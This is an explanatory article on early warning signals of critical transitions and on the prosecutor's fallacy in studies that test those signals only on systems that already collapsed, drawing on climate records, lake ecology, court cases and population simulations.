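# The prosecutor's fallacy in studies of early warning signals before collapse

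## What are early warning signals, and why were they tested on past collapses?

Early warning signals are statistical patterns, usually a rise in variance or autocorrelation, that researchers read as a sign that a system is approaching a critical transition. A critical transition, also called tipping or collapse, is a sudden shift to a different state that is hard to reverse. Researchers have applied the idea to lakes, fisheries, coral reefs, grasslands and parts of the climate. Much of the early evidence for the signals came from records of systems that had already collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argued that choosing records this way makes the signals look more reliable than they are. Understanding their objection requires the theory behind the signals, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

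### A lake that turns turbid

Shallow lakes are the usual example. A shallow lake can be clear, with a bed of water plants, or turbid, full of algae and stirred-up mud. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes the feedbacks that tend to maintain each condition. Plants in a clear lake hold the sediment down and take up nutrients. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and foraging fish keep stirring up the mud, and the tiny animals that eat algae have nowhere to hide from the fish.

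Phosphorus can build up in a clear lake for years with little visible change until, at some level, the plants disappear and the water turns turbid. Lowering the phosphorus to just below that level does not bring the plants back. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s, at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they returned only at concentrations below 0.10. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, dispute that this kind of behaviour helps explain how algal pigment in shallow lakes changes over the long term. But the theory of early warning signals starts from systems that behave as Lake Veluwe did.

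### Why recovery slows down, and what that does to the data

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, start from the simplest equation that produces such a shift. In slightly different notation it is

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as how clear the water is, and a is the safety margin left by outside conditions, which shrinks as phosphorus builds up. While a is positive, there are two points at which x stops changing. The system returns to the stable point at +√a after a small disturbance, but it does not recover if it falls below the unstable point at −√a. As a shrinks to zero, the two points move together, merge and vanish, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. Once a is below zero, the clear state no longer exists, and the lake moves to whatever other stable state there is.

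When a disturbance moves the system a small distance u from its stable point, u approximately follows du/dt = −2√a·u, so it decays exponentially at the rate 2√a. Recovery therefore slows as a falls toward zero, which is called critical slowing down. With a = 1, half of the disturbance is gone after about 0.35 units of time, but with a = 0.01 that takes about 3.5 units. At the bifurcation, the rate is zero.

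Nobody can push an ice-age climate and time its recovery. But weather, or chance births and deaths, disturb real systems constantly, and the size and persistence of the resulting fluctuations depend on how fast the system recovers. Over a stretch of time short enough for conditions to stay roughly constant, the standard model is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random process with a pull towards one fixed point:

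dX = r(θ − X)dt + σdB

The fixed point is θ, the recovery rate is r (the 2√a of the previous paragraph), and σ sets the strength of the random shocks dB. The shocks add variance at the rate σ² per unit of time. The pull removes it at a rate of 2r times the variance already there. The two rates balance when

variance = σ² / 2r

For the autocorrelation, take two observations separated by a time Δt. The system retains a fraction exp(−rΔt) of its earlier deviation from the fixed point, and the remainder of the later deviation comes from fresh shocks that have nothing to do with the earlier one. The correlation between neighbouring observations, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

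autocorrelation = exp(−rΔt)

With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, when r falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.78. In a plot of the data, the fluctuations get wider and each observation looks more like the one before it.

The variance depends on σ as well as on r, so stronger shocks raise it even if recovery does not slow. They do not change the autocorrelation in this model. Both formulas describe a system in statistical equilibrium. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, point out that using them for prediction requires assuming that conditions change slowly enough for the equilibrium to hold at each moment. That assumption becomes less reliable near the bifurcation, where the system takes longest to settle.

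### From a record to a trend

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012), Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues set out the usual procedure and applied it to a simulated stock of grazed vegetation. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, past a bifurcation at about 2.604, and the stock collapsed around step 970.

The analyst first cuts the record off just before the shift, here at step 970, and makes sure that the observations are evenly spaced in time. The analyst then detrends the data by fitting a smooth curve, subtracting it and keeping the residuals. This is necessary because a slow drift in the average makes neighbouring points resemble each other for reasons unrelated to recovery. Choosing how much to smooth takes some judgement, because a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that carry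 the signal.

The analyst then computes the indicator in a sliding window, often half as long as the record. In the grazing example, that means computing the autocorrelation of points 1 to 485, then of points 2 to 486, and so on to the end, producing a series of autocorrelations. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one blurs the change. The two indicators also need different amounts of data. For the Atlantic circulation, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that at the point where 50 years of data are just enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years.

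Last, the analyst measures the trend in the indicator with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. Each possible pair of windows is concordant if the later window has the higher value and discordant if it has the lower one. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the successive values 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 make six pairs. Only the pair 0.4 and 0.3 is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the grazing example, the autocorrelation of the residuals had a tau of 0.944.

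Tau measures how steadily an indicator rises, not how far, so a steady climb from 0.70 to 0.71 scores 1, the maximum. Analysts cannot look up its significance in a standard table, because the standard test assumes independent values and neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. Boettiger and Hastings observe that under this test, any sufficiently large data set yields a significant trend whether or not there is a signal. Analysts therefore need another way to find out what tau a stable system would produce.

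### Three causes of a sudden shift

A slow approach to a bifurcation is only one way a lake or an ocean current can end up in a different state. Another is an outside shock, such as Boettiger and Hastings' example of a sudden jump in fishing effort that pushes a fish population below the threshold for recovery. A third is a chance transition, in which conditions stay constant but an unlucky run of ordinary random fluctuations carries the system across the threshold.

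Only the slow approach is supposed to give the signal, because variance and autocorrelation rise as r falls. In a chance transition, r stays the same up to the collapse, and an outside shock does not change r until it arrives. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, therefore list both among the shifts that critical slowing down should not precede. They also list other exceptions, including some abrupt bifurcations that occur without slowing down and some smooth, harmless changes that occur with it.

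This division is not exact. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a further mechanism, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, and it tips without a bifurcation. Chance also plays a part in most slow approaches to a bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a weak-noise formula for the average wait before a chance transition, which for the equation above with random shocks added is roughly (π/√a)·exp(8a^(3/2)/3σ²). With σ = 0.5, the wait is about 135,000 time units at a = 1 and only about 190 at a = 0.5. So a system approaching a bifurcation will often tip before reaching it, while a system that stays at a = 1 will almost never tip in any given century but will tip over a long enough history.

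From the record alone it is usually hard to tell which of these happened. The state was steady, and then it was different.

### Why researchers turned to the past

The obvious way to test a warning signal is to take many similar systems, drive some towards a bifurcation, leave the others alone and compare them. Researchers have done this with laboratory populations and with a whole lake, using a single neighbouring lake as the control, but nobody can do it with an ice sheet.

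Waiting for the next collapse to test the signals is not much better. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen applied the theory to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, and estimated that under continued high emissions it would collapse around 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128. It will take at least a generation to find out whether that date is right. Continuous direct monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures since 1870 instead. Their forecast is disputed, and *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) shows that apparent warning signals in Atlantic salinity data can arise just because observational coverage improved over the decades.

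Researchers can simulate as many collapses as they need, but a rising signal in a computer model confirms little beyond the theory already built into it. Ice cores and sediments record real collapses and the thousands of years before them, and much of the data is free to download. Researchers still use these records. For example, *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) tests a new method on the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, a series of abrupt warmings during the last ice age. Those events are an awkward choice because Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, noted that theory at the time pointed to chance transitions as their cause.

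### Eight ancient climate shifts

The standard example of this kind of study is *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, by Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008). They reported that nobody had yet found significant slowing down before a shift in real data. They examined eight abrupt shifts that climate scientists widely regarded as significant and for which someone had proposed a self-reinforcing feedback as the mechanism. They state that they did not preselect the examples based on their own preliminary results, but all eight were cases where a shift had occurred.

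Following the procedure described above, they picked the transition points by eye, erring on the early side to exclude the shift itself. They then interpolated the data to even spacing, detrended it, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in a window half the length of the record. The autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, and all eight trends were significant by the ordinary test for Kendall's tau.

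To find out how often a stable system would do the same, they generated 1,000 artificial series for each record by each of three methods. The first drew points from the residuals at random, which preserves the mean and variance but removes the correlation between successive points. The second built series with the same frequency spectrum as the residuals. The third simulated a first-order autoregressive process, the discrete-time version of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. They used the share of artificial series with a tau at least as high as the real one to estimate the probability of getting so high a tau by chance.

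| Shift | Record | Rise in autocorrelation | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of greenhouse Earth, about 34 million years ago | Carbonate in tropical Pacific sediment | Marked (tau 0.83) | Very unlikely |
| End of glaciation IV | Vostok ice core, Antarctica | Moderate | Less clear |
| End of glaciation III | Vostok ice core | Moderate | Quite possibly |
| End of glaciation II | Vostok ice core | Weak | Quite possibly |
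| End of glaciation I, the last ice age | Vostok ice core | Marked (tau 0.80) | Very unlikely |
| Bølling-Allerød transition | GISP2 ice core, Greenland | Weak | Quite possibly |
| End of the Younger Dryas cold period | Sediment from the Cariaco basin | Marked (tau 0.69) | Very unlikely |
| Desertification of North Africa, about 5,000 years ago | Dust in sediment off West Africa | Moderate (tau 0.59) | Quite possibly |

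The North African record shows why tau should be checked this way. Its tau of 0.59 seems fairly high, but it comes from about 30 points spaced almost a century apart. The three convincing records all had more than 450 points.

Dakos and colleagues conceded that about half of the trends might well be due to chance, and based their argument on all eight together. Using Fisher's method, which combines separate probabilities into one, they put the likelihood of getting all eight results by chance below 0.003. This is strong evidence that at least one trend is not due to chance, but several still could be, since three strong records can make the combined probability low even if the others are flukes. As a further check, they ran the same analysis on three climate models driven slowly across a known threshold and obtained taus between 0.87 and 0.91.

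They concluded that slowing down before the shifts was independent evidence that the climate had crossed real tipping points. They also concluded that the method might serve as a "universal early warning signal", because slowing down is a general property of systems near a tipping point, though they said that a sudden large disturbance would give no such warning. The two conclusions depend on each other, because the eight records are a fair test of the signal only if the shifts really were bifurcations, and the signal is the main new evidence that they were.

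Some of the individual results were also fragile. Lenton and colleagues reanalysed three of the records using a second method and a range of window lengths and smoothing widths. The rise in autocorrelation before the end of the Younger Dryas was robust, but the rise before the Bølling-Allerød transition was weak. For the end of the last ice age, one of the three strongest cases in 2008, the second method gave a slight decline. Variance fell before the end of the Younger Dryas, although the simple theory predicts a rise. They suggest that the random shocks may have been weakening at the time, which the formula for the variance allows.

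Apart from these disagreements about how to process a record, there is a problem with the comparison that Dakos and colleagues used to rule out chance. Their artificial series all simulate a stable system that stays stable, rather than one that collapses by chance, and every stretch of climate in the eight real records ended in a shift.

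## What is the prosecutor's fallacy, and where does it enter these studies?

For their eight climate shifts, Dakos and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.003 that stable systems would produce such trends. This is easily mistaken for the probability that the climate was stable. Lawyers have made the same mistake in court, and Boettiger and Hastings open their paper with one such case, a robbery trial in Los Angeles.

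### People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in San Pedro and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted the description. But Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour had been unsure of Malcolm at a line-up.

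To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who told the jury that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a moustache. Multiplying the probabilities of six characteristics gave one chance in 12 million that any given couple would have them all. The prosecutor meant the jury to infer that there was one chance in 12 million that the Collinses were innocent, and the jury convicted them both.

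Malcolm appealed, and the California Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968) for several reasons. The prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities, and the characteristics were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too. Even a correct figure would have measured only how rare such couples were, but the jury had to decide which of them, if any, had committed the robbery. In an appendix, Sullivan accepted the prosecutor's figure for the sake of argument and supposed that nearly 12 million couples could have been at the scene. On those assumptions, given that one couple fitted the description, the chance that at least one other did was about 41%.

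Boettiger and Hastings attribute the reversal to this last mistake alone, which simplifies the court's opinion. The name "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from Thompson and Schumann's *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), not from the case. They introduced it after one of them talked to an experienced deputy district attorney, who insisted that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of the matching characteristic. He reasoned that if the culprit and the defendant share a blood type found in 10% of the population, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have used the same reasoning to argue for innocence.

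### Bayes' theorem

Thompson and Schumann answer the attorney with an example about briefcases. Suppose every lawyer owns one, and so does one person in ten in the general population. By the attorney's method, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. But non-lawyers so outnumber lawyers that most people with briefcases are probably not lawyers.

Bayes' theorem gives the correct calculation. Write P(E|G) for the probability of the evidence E if the suspect is guilty, P(E|I) for its probability if the suspect is innocent, and P(G) and P(I) for the probabilities of guilt and innocence before the evidence came in. Then

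P(G|E) = P(E|G)·P(G) / [P(E|G)·P(G) + P(E|I)·P(I)]

The probability of guilt given a match is the share of guilty people among everyone who matches. If the other evidence makes the suspect 20% likely to be guilty, a match on a blood type shared by 10% of people raises that probability to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 71%. If the other evidence makes guilt only 1% likely, the same match raises it to about 9%.

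Suppose that 12 million couples could have committed the Collins robbery, with no other evidence against any of them. We would expect one innocent couple to match the description in addition to the guilty one. A matching couple would then have about one chance in two of being innocent, not one in 12 million. There was in fact other evidence against the Collinses, so the calculation has to include the prior probability.

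A warning signal can take the place of the blood type. The detection rate is the share of systems approaching a transition in which the signal appears, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other systems in which it appears. The base rate is the share of all monitored systems that are approaching a transition. Anyone who has to act on a warning needs the predictive value, the probability that a system showing the signal really is approaching a transition:

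predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / [detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

### A detection rate of 90% and a predictive value of 6%

Imagine 1,000 lakes, of which 20 are approaching collapse. The signal has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%.

| | Approaching collapse | Not approaching collapse | All lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18 | 294 | 312 |
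| No signal | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| All lakes | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 312 lakes that show the signal, 18 are approaching collapse, so the predictive value is about 6%. Researchers who wait for the 20 lakes to collapse and then examine their records will find the signal in 18 of them and report 90%. Their arithmetic is correct, but it includes only the lakes that collapsed, which are the first column of the table. They would report the same 90% if the signal also appeared in 90% of the healthy lakes, which would make it worthless as a warning.

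The false alarm rate can be higher than the 30% assumed in the example. In simulations for their other 2012 paper, on the limits of detection, Boettiger and Hastings found that a variance signal tuned to detect 90% of approaching transitions had a false alarm rate of 49%. At that rate, the predictive value in the example falls below 4%.

The signal is still informative, even though most of its alarms are false. Dismissing it for that reason would be the mistake that Thompson and Schumann call the defence attorney's fallacy, in which a lawyer points out that thousands of people in the city share the blood type and concludes that the match is irrelevant. In the example, the signal nearly triples the probability that a lake is in trouble, from 2% to 6%. A water authority that inspected only the 312 lakes with a signal would find 18 of the 20 that need help, with less than a third of the work.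 Whether that is good enough depends on how much an inspection costs and how much harm a missed collapse does.

Researchers who compare their results with artificial series, as Dakos and colleagues did, have a false alarm rate of a kind, which is a useful safeguard. But the simulated system is stable by construction, with constant noise and perfect measurements. In real systems that are not approaching a transition, shocks may grow stronger or instruments may improve over the decades, and only records from such systems can show how often these changes produce a signal.

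People also tend not to ask how common the evidence would be if the alternative were true. Thompson and Schumann describe an experiment in which Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to judge whether a man was a professor or a business executive, given that he belonged to the "Bears Club". Most wanted to know what percentage of professors were members, but only half wanted to know what percentage of executives were, although the two figures matter equally. When the experimenters supplied both, most people used both and adjusted their beliefs in the right direction.

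### How chance transitions enter the sample

The example so far assumes that every lake that collapses was approaching a bifurcation. Boettiger and Hastings are at least as concerned with collapses of lakes that were not. In their courtroom comparison, the slow approach to a bifurcation is "guilty" and a chance transition is "innocent". A chance transition may be very unlikely in advance, but that alone doesn't rule it out once someone has searched a long record for transitions.

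In the earlier example of a system that stays at a = 1, the average wait for a chance transition was about 135,000 time units. A window of 1,000 units chosen in advance has a less than 1% probability of containing one. But a record of a million units would contain about seven if the system returned to its original state after each transition, and a researcher who searches the record for abrupt shifts will find them all.

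DNA databases pose the same problem. A DNA profile shared by one person in a million is strong evidence against someone the police already suspected for other reasons. But if they search a database of a million people, they should expect about one match even when the culprit is not in it. The California Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Nelson* (2008) that the rarity of a profile remains relevant after a database search. That is correct, but jurors also need to know how many profiles the police searched. According to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*, most jurors never hear about the increased risk of a false match.

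Now suppose that each of the 980 healthy lakes has a 1% chance of collapsing through bad luck during the study. About 10 of them will, so the researchers will have 30 collapsed lakes instead of 20, and a third of their sample will be healthy lakes that each had only a 1% chance of collapsing.

The effect on the results depends on how often the signal appears before a chance collapse. If it appears before 30% of them, the same rate as in other healthy lakes, the researchers will find it in about 21 of the 30 records. They will report a detection rate of 70%, which is too low, so including chance collapses does not always make the signal look more reliable. But Boettiger and Hastings' simulations, covered in the next section, indicate that the signal is more common before a chance collapse than in stable systems that survive.

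This matters most when researchers use the signal to work out why a system collapsed. Of the 30 collapsed lakes, 20 were approaching a bifurcation, and 18 of those show the signal. If 3 of the 10 chance collapses also show it, the probability that a collapsed lake with the signal was driven to a bifurcation is 86%. If 6 of them show it, the probability is 75%, not much above the 67% for collapsed lakes overall.

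### Does the legal name fit?

The courtroom comparison is imperfect because researchers who have only collapsed systems have less information than the attorney who thought his defendant was 90% likely to be guilty. The attorney knew the false alarm rate, since 10% of innocent people have the blood type. The detection rate was 100%, because a guilty defendant is certain to match. He left out only the prior probability of guilt. The researchers know at most the detection rate, and lack both the false alarm rate and the prior probability of collapse.

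The common core of the prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, use the term for confusing how often a signal precedes a known transition with how often a transition follows a signal. By this definition, a researcher who finds the signal in 18 of 20 collapsed lakes can report a detection rate of 90% without committing the fallacy, but it would be a fallacy to read that 90% as the chance that a lake showing the signal will collapse. Dakos and colleagues never stated a predictive value, although a "universal early warning signal" would need a reasonably high one to be of much use.

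The name "prosecutor's fallacy" fits chance transitions less well, because they alter the sample before anyone has calculated a probability. A researcher who understands Bayes' theorem could still be misled by them. "Selection on the outcome", or conditional selection, is more exact, because it describes what the researchers did and covers both problems. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes the mistake as selecting data on the condition that the system tipped. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) distinguish the practice of conditioning on observed transitions from the prosecutor's fallacy, which is an error that practice can produce.

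### What controls would add

Medical researchers routinely select on the outcome. To study a rare disease, they often start with patients who already have it, because following thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill would take too long. In a case-control study, they then compare how often some earlier exposure or symptom occurred in these patients and in a control group without the disease.

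The same design would work for the lakes. A study could compare the 20 lakes that were approaching collapse with a random 20 of the others. The signal would appear in 18 of the first group and, on average, in 6 of the second, which gives the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Within the study, 18 of the 24 lakes with a signal, or 75%, were approaching collapse, but that share is higher than the true predictive value only because the researchers chose to make half of their sample collapsing lakes. Applying Bayes' theorem to the two rates and the true base rate of 2% recovers the predictive value of 6%.

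Medical researchers usually report an odds ratio, which does not depend on how many controls they choose. Here the odds of a signal are 18 to 2 in the collapsing lakes and 6 to 14 in the controls, so the ratio is 21, the same as in the full set of 1,000. Du Plessis and colleagues favour informedness, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, or 0.6 here, and does not depend on the mix of systems either. Both measures are suitable for comparing one signal with another. But a signal with an odds ratio of 21 can have a predictive value of only 6%, even though the ratio sounds like that of a nearly infallible warning.

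Proverbio and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ten beehives in northern Italy, five infested with a parasitic mite and five nearly free of it. All the infested colonies collapsed and the others survived. Most of the indicators they calculated from hive temperature separated the two groups no better than guessing. The even split came from the experiment's design, so it can't be used to estimate how often colonies collapse elsewhere.

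Good controls are harder to find for ecosystems than for patients. They have to come from the same population as the collapsed systems, because a set of unusually quiet lakes would make the false alarm rate look too low. A control lake may also be about to collapse, in which case researchers would count a correct warning as a false alarm. The record of a collapsed lake has a natural end just before the shift, but researchers have to choose where to end the record of a control.

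The base rate is another difficulty. For lakes or beehives, researchers can monitor them over a long period and count how many collapse in a decade, although some of those collapses will be due to chance. There is only one Atlantic overturning circulation, so its base rate has to be a prior probability, like the jury's initial estimate of guilt. Du Plessis and colleagues list model simulations, records of past climates and expert judgement as possible sources for it. They also argue that a forecast needs a time limit, because a collapse predicted without a date can never be ruled out. With the rates in the example, a signal raises the probability of collapse from 2% to 6%, from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%, depending on the prior.

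### When collapsed systems are enough

Records of past collapses are still useful for forming hypotheses. A researcher who notices that autocorrelation rose before several collapses has found something worth testing, provided the test uses other data.

Studies of past collapses can provide a detection rate if independent evidence shows that the systems were approaching a bifurcation. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers worsen the conditions themselves, so they know the cause. For a lake, decades of phosphorus measurements could help establish it. The evidence must not include the rise in variance or autocorrelation, because selecting systems on that basis would guarantee a high detection rate. If the cause is known and the signal is usually absent before such collapses, it is a poor warning, whatever its false alarm rate.

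The eight climate shifts studied in 2008 do not meet this condition, because the main new evidence that they were bifurcations was the signal itself. Even if all eight were independent bifurcations, finding the signal in every one would give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the detection rate. This result also counts any rise in autocorrelation as a signal, however weak, and a stable system with constant noise produces a rise about half the time.

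## How can a collapse that happens by chance show a rising signal?

Boettiger and Hastings found in simulations that both indicators tend to rise before chance collapses, even though the recovery rate r does not change beforehand and no warning would be expected. A system that stays stable can collapse only through an unusual run of bad luck, and the record that researchers later analyse includes that run.

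### Where the idea came from

Boettiger, who was Hastings' doctoral student, kept his research notebook online. In an entry from October 2010, *Wrong picture, wrong model*, he compared two pictures of a collapse. In the textbook bifurcation, the average state declines steadily as conditions worsen and then drops. But in the collapses that people described, the average seemed to stay level until the drop. Boettiger noted that a system with two stable states will produce this pattern without any change in conditions, if it runs for long enough. He suggested looking at the climate records that Dakos and colleagues had used. In the same entry, he also built a model that loses stability while its average stays level, so a level average does not prove that a collapse was due to chance.

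Months later, Boettiger remarked to Hastings that studies of historical records could be selecting chance transitions, and that this selection might produce patterns that look like traditional warning signals. Boettiger recalls that Hastings encouraged him to demonstrate this, then to write it up, and suggested the title about the prosecutor's fallacy.

### A population under constant conditions

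They simulated a population in which births and deaths happen one at a time and at random. With n individuals alive, the average rates per unit of time are

births = K·n² / (n² + h²)

deaths = e·n + a

The highest possible birth rate is K = 500. The birth rate is half that when the population is h = 200, and it falls steeply in smaller populations, as in species whose members struggle to find mates when few are left. Each individual dies at the rate e = 0.5, and another a = 180 die per unit of time regardless of population size, as under a fixed harvest.

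| Population | Births | Deaths | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 230 | −130 |
| 250 | 305 | 305 | about 0 |
| 350 | 377 | 355 | +22 |
| 504 | 432 | 432 | about 0 |
| 600 | 450 | 480 | −30 |

Setting births equal to deaths gives a stable population of about 504 and a collapse threshold of about 250. Above the threshold, the population tends to return to 504, but below it, deaths outnumber births and the population declines toward extinction.

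All four parameters stay fixed during each run, so a never rises from 180 to about 202, where a saddle-node bifurcation would occur. The recovery rate near 504 stays at about 0.27 throughout, which means a small disturbance loses half its size in about 2.6 time units. The formula for the variance, with births plus deaths as the strength of the shocks, gives a standard deviation of about 40, and the population has to fall by more than six standard deviations to reach the threshold. Every collapse in the simulation is therefore a chance transition, with no approaching bifurcation for a warning signal to detect.

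About 1% of the runs collapse. The preprint by Boettiger and Hastings gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, but 20,000 is almost certainly right, since their 266 collapses are 1.3% of 20,000 but would be 27% of 1,000. The smaller figure is probably the size of a batch, because the code Boettiger (2013) posted for the same model in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* simulates 20 batches of 1,000 runs. Each run in that code lasts 5,000 time units, and an individual lives for little more than one time unit on average. If 1.3% of such runs collapse, the average wait for a collapse is about 370,000 time units.

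### Comparing collapsed runs with unselected ones

Boettiger and Hastings then treated the simulated collapses as researchers treat historical ones, keeping only the runs that had collapsed and cutting off each record just before the population reached the threshold. They computed Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation by the usual procedure, with a window half as long as the record. For comparison, they did the same with runs not selected for collapse, nearly all of which survived.

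In the unselected runs, tau is distributed symmetrically around zero, as expected for a stable system. In the collapsed runs, the distribution shifts towards positive values for both indicators. The two distributions overlap, so a single high tau does not identify a run that is about to collapse. But an analyst who raises an alarm whenever tau exceeds some high value will get more alarms from the chance collapses than from the unselected runs, and all of these alarms will wrongly indicate an approaching bifurcation.

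The same bias appeared in chance collapses in Robert May's grazing model, in which vegetation grows towards a limit while animals eat it. The bias therefore does not depend on the particular birth and death rates of the first model.

The comparison establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. In the 2013 code, the records of collapsed runs contain the last 200 observations before the threshold, while the unselected records contain 501. Shorter records produce more extreme values of tau, so some of the difference in spread could come from length. Length can't explain the shift, because shortening the record of a stable system makes high and low values more common by the same amount. Boettiger (2012) was also somewhat puzzled that the comparison distribution narrowed as he added runs. Adding runs should make the estimate of the spread more precise without reducing the spread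 itself. The smoothing used to draw the curve may be the cause, since it widens a small sample more than a large one.

### How bad luck imitates a warning

Suppose the population has drifted down to 350. It has about 377 births and 355 deaths per unit of time, so on average it gains 22 individuals and climbs back. To stay at 350, it needs 22 more deaths than average in each unit of time, and to keep falling it needs even more. The longer it stays near 350, the longer this bad luck has to last. If we treat the random births and deaths as continuous noise, each extra time unit spent at 350 makes the whole path about 28% less probable.

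A slow descent is therefore very unlikely. So is an extremely fast one, because it requires a larger excess of deaths. Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with rare events, gives the most likely speed between these extremes. In a model like this one, the population falls about as fast as it would normally have climbed back. At a population of 350, that means losing 22 individuals per unit of time instead of gaining them, with about 355 births and 377 deaths, the reverse of the usual rates. The imbalance is small compared with the total of more than 700 births and deaths per unit of time, but it has to persist nearly all the way to the threshold.

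Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, used this theory to explain their earlier result. In a simple stable system, the wait for a large deviation grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the duration of the final excursion grows only with the logarithm of that size, so large deviations are rare but happen quickly. Without noise, the simulated population would take about 18 time units to climb from 260 to 490, so a typical fall from 490 to 260 takes about as long. The average wait before such a fall ends in collapse is about 20,000 times longer.

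The fall raises both indicators. Variance increases because the last windows contain part of the fall as well as the usual fluctuations. If the population falls steadily from 500 to 250 within a window, the values have a variance of about 5,200, compared with about 1,600 in normal times. Autocorrelation increases because neighbouring observations during a long fall are nearly always on the same side of the window's average. The population crosses that average only once as it falls, whereas ordinary fluctuations cross it repeatedly.

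As the window slides forward, it includes more of the descent, and the indicators rise. Kendall's tau is then positive, indicating a rising trend, as it would if recovery had slowed. The same happens in large fluctuations that do not end in collapse, and this result became central to the later dispute.

Someone looking at such a record would easily conclude that something was pulling the population down. Boettiger and Hastings note that this illusion has confused people before. They cite Russell Lande's 1985 argument that long periods of stability followed by rapid evolutionary change could arise entirely from small random steps. They also cite Drake and Griffen's 2009 study, which found the pattern outside simulations, in local extinctions of experimental populations.

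### Sampling interval and record length

Boettiger's first attempt to show the effect failed. *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, dated 16 February 2012, describes 1,000 runs, of which 129 collapsed. The values of tau for the variance ranged from −1 to 1 in both groups, and the collapsed runs looked no different from the survivors. Some of the 129 showed a rising variance, but no more than one would expect by chance. Boettiger wrote that in this sense it was not much of a fallacy, and suspected that the fluctuation behind each crash was happening faster than he was sampling.

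The code from this early stage supports his suspicion. Each run lasts 50,000 time units and has 1,000 observations, or one every 50 time units. These runs are ten times as long as the later ones, which explains why about 13% of them collapsed instead of 1.3%. A fall that takes 18 time units will usually fit between two observations. By the formula exp(−rΔt), the correlation between observations 50 time units apart is also practically zero, so the record contains practically no information about how the population moves from one moment to the next.

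Four days later, in *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger took 50,000 observations over 5,000 time units, one every 0.1. He found the effect, most strongly for variance, but not in a model-based estimate made on the same runs. This version also had a weakness, because the records ran until the population was extinct. They included the collapse itself, a fall from 250 to zero that would inflate the variance of any record. The published analysis stops before the threshold, and the shift still appears.

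The record also has to include some calm before the fall, or there will be nothing for the indicator to rise from. But in a very long record, only a few of the windows contain any of the fall. Suppose that the fall takes up a share s of the record, less than half, and that the sliding window is half the record's length. Then a share 2s of the window positions include part of the fall. If the indicator rises steadily from the moment the fall enters the window, and has no trend before that, then

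tau ≈ 1 − (1 − 2s)²

This is because pairs of windows from the calm period cancel out on average, and every other pair is concordant.

| Share of the record taken up by the fall | Tau due to the fall alone |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

In the 2013 code, the records of collapsed runs cover 20 time units, only slightly longer than a typical fall from 490 to 260. Such short records work well for showing that the bias exists, but they don't reliably indicate how large it is in a record that covers hundreds of recovery times.

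The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a chance transition would have to last to explain the three most convincing climate records from 2008, which had taus of 0.69, 0.80 and 0.83. To produce these values on its own, the transition would have to take up between 22% and 29% of each record, even though Dakos and colleagues placed their cut-offs on the early side. That is a long time for a transition that should be quick according to large deviation theory, but it is possible if the climate recovers slowly compared with the length of the record.

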